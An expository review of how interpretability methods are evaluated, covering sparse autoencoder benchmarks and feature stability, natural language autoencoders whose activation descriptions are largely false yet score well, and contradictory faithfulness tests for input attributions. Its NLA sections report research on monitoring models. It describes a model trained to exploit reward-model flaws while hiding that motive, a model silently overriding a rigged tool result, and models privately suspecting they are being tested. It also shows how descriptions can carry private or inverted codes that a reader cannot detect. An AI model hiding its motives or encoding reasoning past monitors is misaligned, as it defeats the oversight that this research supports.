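The simplest check was to score the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The seed affects things like which examples the benchmark uses, so any variation in the scores is noise. Chanin used the size of this noise to calculate how far apart two scores, each from a single run, must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

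| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the one-feature, five-dataset version of probing. The gap between their scores, 0.69 and 0.72, is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin would require between two single runs. Part of the apparent match may therefore reflect a noisy test, though averaging over three runs reduced the noise.

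The spurious correlation removal score in the table starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender. For the targeted probe perturbation score, researchers switch off the features linked to one class and check that classifiers for the other classes still work.

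To test whether the scores track real quality, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and correlated each score with how well the learned directions matched the true features. Probing did well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 on tasks that combined several features, including some too rare to expect the autoencoder to learn. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of ten features. Spurious correlation removal reached 0.65 with ten features but fell to −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to score lower. Even with ten features, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this metric.

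Probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 features, it was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder on the simplest tasks, although the average cosine similarity between the autoencoders' features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing in this way because both require real text or a real language model.

In the last check, which followed autoencoders through training, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with 500 features both fell over time, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.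 On several of the other scores, including probing with one feature, a different variant scored best for each random start.

Chanin recommends against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable of the scores. Reconstruction error gives the clearest and most stable ranking of similar autoencoders, which makes it attractive for measuring progress, but the artificial tests show that it can improve without the features getting any better.

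### Finding the same features twice

Even without knowing the true features, researchers can check whether independent training runs find the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

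About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

This is evidence against a strong form of the idea behind the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed that many directions were still near their random starting points early in training, after most of the improvement in reconstruction. They suggested that autoencoders might succeed mainly by slightly adjusting random directions. But if two runs start from unrelated directions and each moves as far towards the same feature as the soft-frozen rule allows, the cosine between the two resulting directions is only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Directions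 that agree to 0.7 across nearly all of 96 runs must have moved much further. The experiments used different models and designs, so this doesn't rule out small adjustments in the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

Many of the unstable features seem to reflect real non-identifiability. Individual features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. More data did not remove the problem in GPT-2, where about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

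Features can become less reproducible as reconstruction improves. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features in a TopK autoencoder from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), three designs trained on an image model all explained 96% of the variance, but the average similarity of matched features across runs was 0.88 for TopK, 0.81 for BatchTopK and 0.69 for Matching Pursuit.

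Reconstruction error also levels off long before the features stabilize. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the feature directions from different runs were still no more alike than those of random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

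Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that some other scores settle as early as loss recovered does. Probing and targeted probe perturbation scores were close to their final values after 5 million tokens, 1% of the full run, and interpretability was sometimes higher with less data. The share of matching features was low, at 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, but the test was strict. The encoder and decoder directions both had to have a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the full run. When the encoder and decoder only had to agree on which feature was the closest counterpart, the shares were 67% and 83%.

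The looser test can pair features that have little in common. In one example with moderate similarity, it matched a feature for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs, the features had the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared their random starting weights. If so, independent runs might agree even less.

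Ghosh and colleagues add a theorem about when more data will make two autoencoders converge on the same features. It requires that both minimise the same error, that training finds the minimum, and that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Nobody has shown that this last condition holds for language models.

Measuring reproducibility reveals one failure that interpretability scores can miss. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether the language model is trained or has random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, interpretability could again be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

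Features that recur across training runs can still be wrong, since every run could, for example, merge two concepts that nearly always occur together. Requiring stability also doesn't recover rare features that most runs miss. A feature active once in 100,000 tokens barely affects reconstruction, but it might be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

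## False text explanations that reconstruct activations well

A sparse autoencoder's features have no names, so someone has to study the inputs that activate each feature and guess what it stands for. A natural language autoencoder skips this step by describing a model's activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to audit the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model before its release. The main score is again explained variance, which can be almost as high even when nearly every claim in the text is false.

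### From activations to text and back

The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe the activations of one layer at one token, which are inserted into the prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and estimates the original activations.

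To create the initial training examples, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a model would have to be thinking about to predict the next token. They then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the guesses. After this stage, explained variance is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

After that, Claude's guesses play no direct part. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely in future. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style. The score is

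explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the list of activations scaled to length 1, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the mean activation and E stands for the average over many texts. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. In some early runs without Claude's examples, the text degenerated into gibberish while explained variance went up.

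Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof that no reconstruction score can rule out false text. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as swapping "agrees" and "refuses" wherever they occur. Build a new pair in which the verbalizer writes σ(V(h)) and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading. The reconstruction is then

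R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so the score is exactly the same, but a person reading the text would learn the opposite of what the original text conveyed. Non-identifiable dictionaries leave a similar freedom in sparse autoencoders. The proof shows that such pairs exist, not that training produces them.

### A start from false descriptions

Denamganaï also cites a July 2026 experiment that came close to producing one. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a fifth of the usual number of documents. One run started normally. For another, they asked Claude to write statements related to each text but entirely false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

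| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start lowered the final score by only 0.02, although 99.3% of the resulting claims were implausible. In the normal run, reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction but made the text less plausible.

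To measure plausibility, the researchers took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims. Claude scored each claim from 0 (false or nonsensical) to 1 (true), with partial credit in between, and skipped claims it could not check. The percentages are averages of these scores. Claude judged the claims against the text given to the model, because it had no access to the model's computation.

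An explanation can be implausible given the text but true of the model's computation, or plausible but false of the computation. If a user writes in English but the model treats them as a Russian speaker, "the user is Russian" is implausible given the text but describes the model correctly. Conversely, "the text is about dogs" can be true of the text even if the activations contain nothing about dogs and the verbalizer guessed. The researchers therefore avoided calling the claims false, but it is hard to believe that Qwen2.5-7B internally represented the thousands of wrong details in the false-start descriptions.

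Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of bad text. In another run, every starting description ended with the same statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activations and uses up limited space. False statements that vary with the input can survive because they may still be informative.

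Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that descriptions got worse as reconstruction improved. They trained autoencoders for three open models and tracked an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects, which had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with explained variance. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. In descriptions from four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training.

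Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, emphasised that the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved, and Lek and colleagues confirm this. They used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge model who had lent the book. During training, the description of the right text became more helpful to the judge relative to the description of the other text. With the released autoencoders, a judge could also pick a text's true continuation from ten options in 97% to 99% of cases. A description can evidently identify its text even when most of its claims are unsupported.

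### True fragments and informative errors

One proposed cause is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true fragments. The descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token the model had read. *Some observations about NLA explanations* attributes this format to the instructions for Claude's examples. Claude nearly always quoted this token correctly, even when the researchers asked it to make every statement false. Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. The researchers who ran the false-start experiment trained an autoencoder on last paragraphs alone, and it reached an explained variance of 0.67.

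In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on other details. Dingeto took descriptions from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing and became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the general subject.

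The other proposed cause is that the verbalizer's errors encode correct information. If the verbalizer names the wrong king but always one from the right dynasty, the reconstructor can infer the dynasty from the false name.

A swap test in the post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* supports this explanation. The test used an autoencoder trained for Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the autoencoder's descriptions had no support in the input. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for replacing the topics and styles.

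This seems to contradict Dingeto's result, but Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the post's author changed all the specific details together. Descriptions often repeat a detail, so changing one mention may leave enough others to reconstruct the activation. The swaps also included quotations, and part of the drop may come from losing a correctly quoted last token. The test therefore shows that specific words matter, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the false words from that of the true ones.

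A code could also be private, with words that only one reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in small autoencoders trained on artificial stories with known content. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could hardly use the false words but still used the true ones.

The evidence for private codes in full-sized models is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and explained variance dropped only slightly. This makes a code in the exact wording unlikely. But a paraphrase of a false claim makes the same false claim, so the test can't rule out a code made of false claims. Denamganaï gave each model's reconstructor descriptions of the other model's activations. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's on Qwen's descriptions, but Qwen's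 did somewhat worse than Gemma's on Gemma's descriptions. Both autoencoders were built with the same recipe, so they may share conventions that a person wouldn't know.

The two causes are compatible. The correct last token is the simplest explanation for why the false start hurt reconstruction so little, and errors with the right general theme could explain much of the rest.

### Telling a true account from a close rival

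Someone who uses these descriptions to monitor an AI system needs correct details as well as the general subject. Denamganaï tested for such details with about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation and up to eight versions of each account with one or two false details. A judge model then had to pick out the true account.

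In some lineups, the judge can pick the right answer without the evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as the floor of a ratio score. With the transcript, the judge scored 92% to 100%. With the autoencoder's description of the activations, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, methods that used the description or the reconstructor scored 58% to 74% for Qwen.

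Each description covers only one position near the end of a conversation, so it may omit details that are in the transcript. Denamganaï therefore added a question that the transcript can't settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A simple linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

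Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar distinction on philosophical grounds. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activations. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false purpose whose wording had a similar effect on the reconstructor, would hardly change the score. Only an experiment on the model could show whether the state softens bad news.

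### Validation by steering and auditing

The best autoencoders in the false-start experiment made far fewer plausible claims than the one Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, a judge found support for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about finer details. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was just 7.6%, though the judges and texts were different. Yet explained variance was lower for Opus 4.6, at 0.61, than for the Qwen run, at 0.70. The size of the model may explain the gap in accuracy, but the two autoencoders were also trained differently. The figures show that explained variance predicts accuracy poorly from one model to another.

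Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They treat the results as hypotheses to test by other means. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the responses, and they then found such examples in the training data. This is strong validation because the check used neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor.

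In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method that traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features supported this account.

The researchers also tested descriptions by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using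 "rabbit" and ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

In a second example, the user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt offered a reward for even ones. The edit changed a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with this edit made the model choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not include the word "odd", so the result is harder to explain as steering simply making a particular word more likely.

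Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn edited text into directions that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were true, because a direction towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had never planned to use "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld add that the reward edit may act like a new instruction in the prompt, in which case its effect would not show that the model already held a belief about rewards. Earlier work with other methods had already found rhyme planning in Claude Haiku 3.5, so steering isn't the only evidence for the rabbit plan.

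The auditing test is closer to practical use. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models (models that score answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate it. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on the layer, because explanations from a later layer included specific biases but not reward models. The method gave no advantage when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents describing the flaws.

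It is harder to check whether descriptions reveal that a model suspects a test when it doesn't say so. Such suspicions appeared in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The evidence therefore supports a link between the descriptions and something that distinguishes tests from normal use, but that may not be a belief.

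In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer known facts about texts: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions can therefore reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear for stronger models.

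### Changes to the reward

If false details are not necessary for reconstruction, a different reward might replace them with true ones. The Qwen 3.6-27B post added a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while explained variance went from 0.413 to 0.419. At least in this model, many false details could therefore be replaced without making reconstruction worse. But the reward only checks for exact matches, so a false sentence containing names copied from the text would also earn it.

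Bazzani and Mossing instead based the reward on a judge model, which compared each description with the preceding text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mostly because its descriptions became vague. They got better results by adding the reward only for the last 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

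Rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on worked less well. Dingeto found that the verbalizer raised this reward by merging and rearranging sentences, but its individual claims did not improve on a separate test.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because of a weakness in squared error, which the four points of table X from the first example illustrate. Suppose the activations are equally likely to be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1), and a description correctly places them on the first axis. Two opposite points remain, and their mean is zero. Any guess of length 1 then has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description, so the reward gives no credit for true information of this kind.

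In the Flow-NLA method, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activations and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1,0) and (0,1), the description now helps, because it rules out (0,1). The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many levels of noise.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard reward | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
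|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Classification accuracy, which measures how well a judge can answer questions about the source text from the description, hardly changed. Unsupported claims became less common in all three models but still made up most of the claims in the descriptions. This is not surprising, since the new reward doesn't check claims against the source either.

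Shorter descriptions would at least give readers fewer claims to check. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports that a small length penalty shortened descriptions for Qwen3-8B by about 40% and lowered explained variance by only 0.015.

More training with the standard reward is not a reliable alternative. Bazzani and Mossing followed several versions of the autoencoder through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All test scores improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model had solved a maths problem.

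## Tests of input explanations that contradict one another

Natural language autoencoders describe the inside of a network. An older kind of explanation shows which parts of the input, such as pixels, words or entries on a form, mattered for a decision. A doctor might use one to check that a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and a bank might use one to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved on that input. They have many tests of faithfulness, and two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

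### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance. A rationale only lists the features that mattered, and researchers often make one from an attribution by taking the k features with the highest values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common tests. In each, s(x) is the model's score for its own answer on input x, such as the probability of the class it predicted.

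Infidelity tests whether an attribution φ predicts how the score changes when the input changes:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here, I is the list of amounts the researcher subtracts from each feature, φ·I is the sum of these amounts after each is multiplied by its feature's importance, and E is the average over a chosen set of changes. The best value is 0.

The other two tests apply to a rationale R:

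sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the features in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R)

An explanation is better when its sufficiency value is low, meaning that the features in R nearly reproduce the score by themselves, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning that the score drops without them.

### A reversal with three features

Suppose a model's score is 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4 × c, all three features equal 1, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. The score is 1 before any feature is deleted. Features a and b are interchangeable, like two sentences in a film review that both praise the film.

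| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Among the single features, {a} scores better on sufficiency and {c} on comprehensiveness. The two metrics also conflict for two-feature rationales, where {a, c} scores better on sufficiency and {a, b} on comprehensiveness.

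Infidelity can even rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on how the researcher deletes features. The attribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) splits the credit between a and b, while (0, 0, 0.4) gives them none. If the researcher deletes one feature at a time, the model's score drops by 0, 0 and 0.4, so the first attribution has an infidelity of 0.06 and the second has 0. If the researcher deletes all three at once, the model's score drops by 1, so the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.36.

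Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and three attributions, each of which beats the other two on a different test. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not unusual.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four attribution methods on a trained network's sentiment judgement of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, came last on sufficiency but first on a test of how many words must be deleted, starting with the most important, before the decision changes. Word omission, which deletes each word in turn and records the change in the score, came first on sufficiency and last on the deletion test.

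Images can have interchangeable parts too. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture in which a highlighted region and the rest of the picture each lead the model to the right answer. The highlighted region is a valid explanation, but it does badly on a deletion test because the model can still answer correctly from the rest of the picture.

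### What "faithfulness" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into three choices. The researcher has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight tests in this way, including these six:

| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
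|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A chosen set of changes | The drop matches the attribution's prediction | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features deleted | Larger drops for sets with more total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Large drop | Single value |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features deleted step by step | Large drop | Average |
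| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale deleted | Small drop | Single value |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | High score | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness that leaves these three choices open, rather than because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. All eight tests compare a claim about the model with the model's scores, but a list of features alone doesn't specify which claim to test. The rationale {a} could mean that the score depends on a, which is false in the example because b can replace it. It could also mean that a alone supports most of the score, which is true. Whether {a} is faithful therefore depends on which claim is tested.

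Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. It must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and these must describe the factors the lender actually used. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its Shapley value, which is the average change in score when the applicant's value for that factor is replaced with the reference's, taken over all the orders in which the factors could be replaced. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

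One of the example methods in the official interpretation of the rules compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. This comparison also shows applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

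The rules are less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

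Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. When two factors are present and each is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, just as deleting a has no effect while b is present. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of test open. Their framework identifies what lenders and auditors need to justify, but a lender could still try several defensible tests and report the one that supports the reasons it prefers to give.

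### Tests that measure badly

The tests may also contradict one another because some of them are poor measurements. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to show this with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about single pixels, so anyone can see which pixels led to the answer. The researchers trained a tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number calculated from the count of each shape. Their explanation for an image consisted of the pixels on the tree's path, each weighted by how well its question had sorted the training images. They considered this explanation perfect, so a sound test should give it a perfect score.

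| Test | Expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (deletes one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (area over the perturbation curve) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

According to the abstract, even the best test was 30% away from the expected value. Based on average scores, the best test was 21% away on black backgrounds and 51% away on textured ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the current tests are not reliable enough for real use.

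But the explanations were not perfect by the measure these tests use. Suppose the tree's first question is very informative overall, but both branches lead to the same answer for one particular image. The pixel in that question gets a large weight, although deleting it changes nothing. The explanation and the test then measure different things, as in the cases Shanklin and colleagues describe. The target of 1 is also unrealistic for region perturbation, which averages the drop in the model's output. If the output starts at 0.5, it would have to fall well below zero for the explanation to score 1.

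The difference between the two backgrounds is better evidence of bad measurement. The shapes, the prediction task and the way of making explanations stayed the same, yet the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30. The researchers had to train a new tree for the textured images, but blacking out pixels also produces a much stranger picture in those images than on a black background.

Chan and colleagues used a standard that doesn't require a perfect explanation. They paired explanations from real attribution methods with random importance values and counted how often the real explanation scored higher on each test. For BERT, it scored higher in 76.7% of pairs on average for comprehensiveness and 73.6% for sufficiency. The figure was only 8.1% for a test of whether deleting the single most important word changes the decision. This is far below 50% because deleting one word rarely changes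 a decision, so the real and random explanations usually tied. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend this kind of check to explanations written as sentences.

The one-word test is therefore too coarse to be useful. But measurement error can't explain every contradiction. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best in this comparison, yet they still give conflicting results in the three-feature model, where every value is exact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different tests and reporting where their results conflict.

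### Deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often use a deletion test, in which they remove features in steps, starting with the most important, and record how quickly the model's score falls. In an insertion test, they start with a blank or blurred image, restore features in the same order and record how quickly the score rises. Both tests use images with holes or blurred areas that may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score can change because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) found in *F-Fidelity* that a plain deletion test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

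In 2019, Hooker and others proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks as most important from all the images, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the network, because it has trained on images like them. By this standard, many popular attribution methods did no better than random deletion.

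This may reflect ROAR more than the methods, because deletion can leave clues to the right answer. For example, deleting every pixel of a bird leaves a hole in the shape of a bird. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that a later method, ROAD, addresses this problem by filling in the missing pixels instead of retraining.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a second clue. Suppose 60% of the photographs with wheels show trucks and 40% show cars, so that wheels are evidence for "truck" and against "car". ROAR deletes the wheels from photographs of trucks, where they get high importance, and leaves them in photographs of cars, where they get negative importance. After deletion, every photograph that still has wheels shows a car, so the new network can use wheels to recognise cars perfectly.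 A correct attribution therefore leads to high accuracy after retraining, which ROAR treats as a sign of a bad explanation.

Cai and colleagues therefore keep the most important features and delete the rest. They also save time by fine-tuning the original network instead of training a new one. Their fastest version adjusts only the final classification layer, which takes about 1% as much computation as full retraining.

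Cai and colleagues compared three attribution methods on three small image datasets, deleting 90% of each image. With ROAR, all three methods looked worse than random deletion, and their ranking changed between datasets. With the new tests, integrated gradients always came first. Cai and colleagues had expected this on theoretical grounds and treat it as support for their tests. But the expected ranking isn't known to be correct, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would provide. On a larger transformer network, integrated gradients did about as badly as random selection.

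Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison to check their own test, F-Fidelity. They took explanations from an established method and added increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew that the noisier explanations should rank lower. F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on images with randomly chosen parts removed, so the pattern of missing parts doesn't depend on any explanation. It then deletes a random selection of the features that an explanation marks as important, never removing more than was missing from the fine-tuning images.

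The table shows the rank correlation between the amount of noise and each test's rating of the explanation, for the image dataset CIFAR-100. A perfect test would score −1.

| Test | SmoothGrad Squared explanations | Grad-CAM explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

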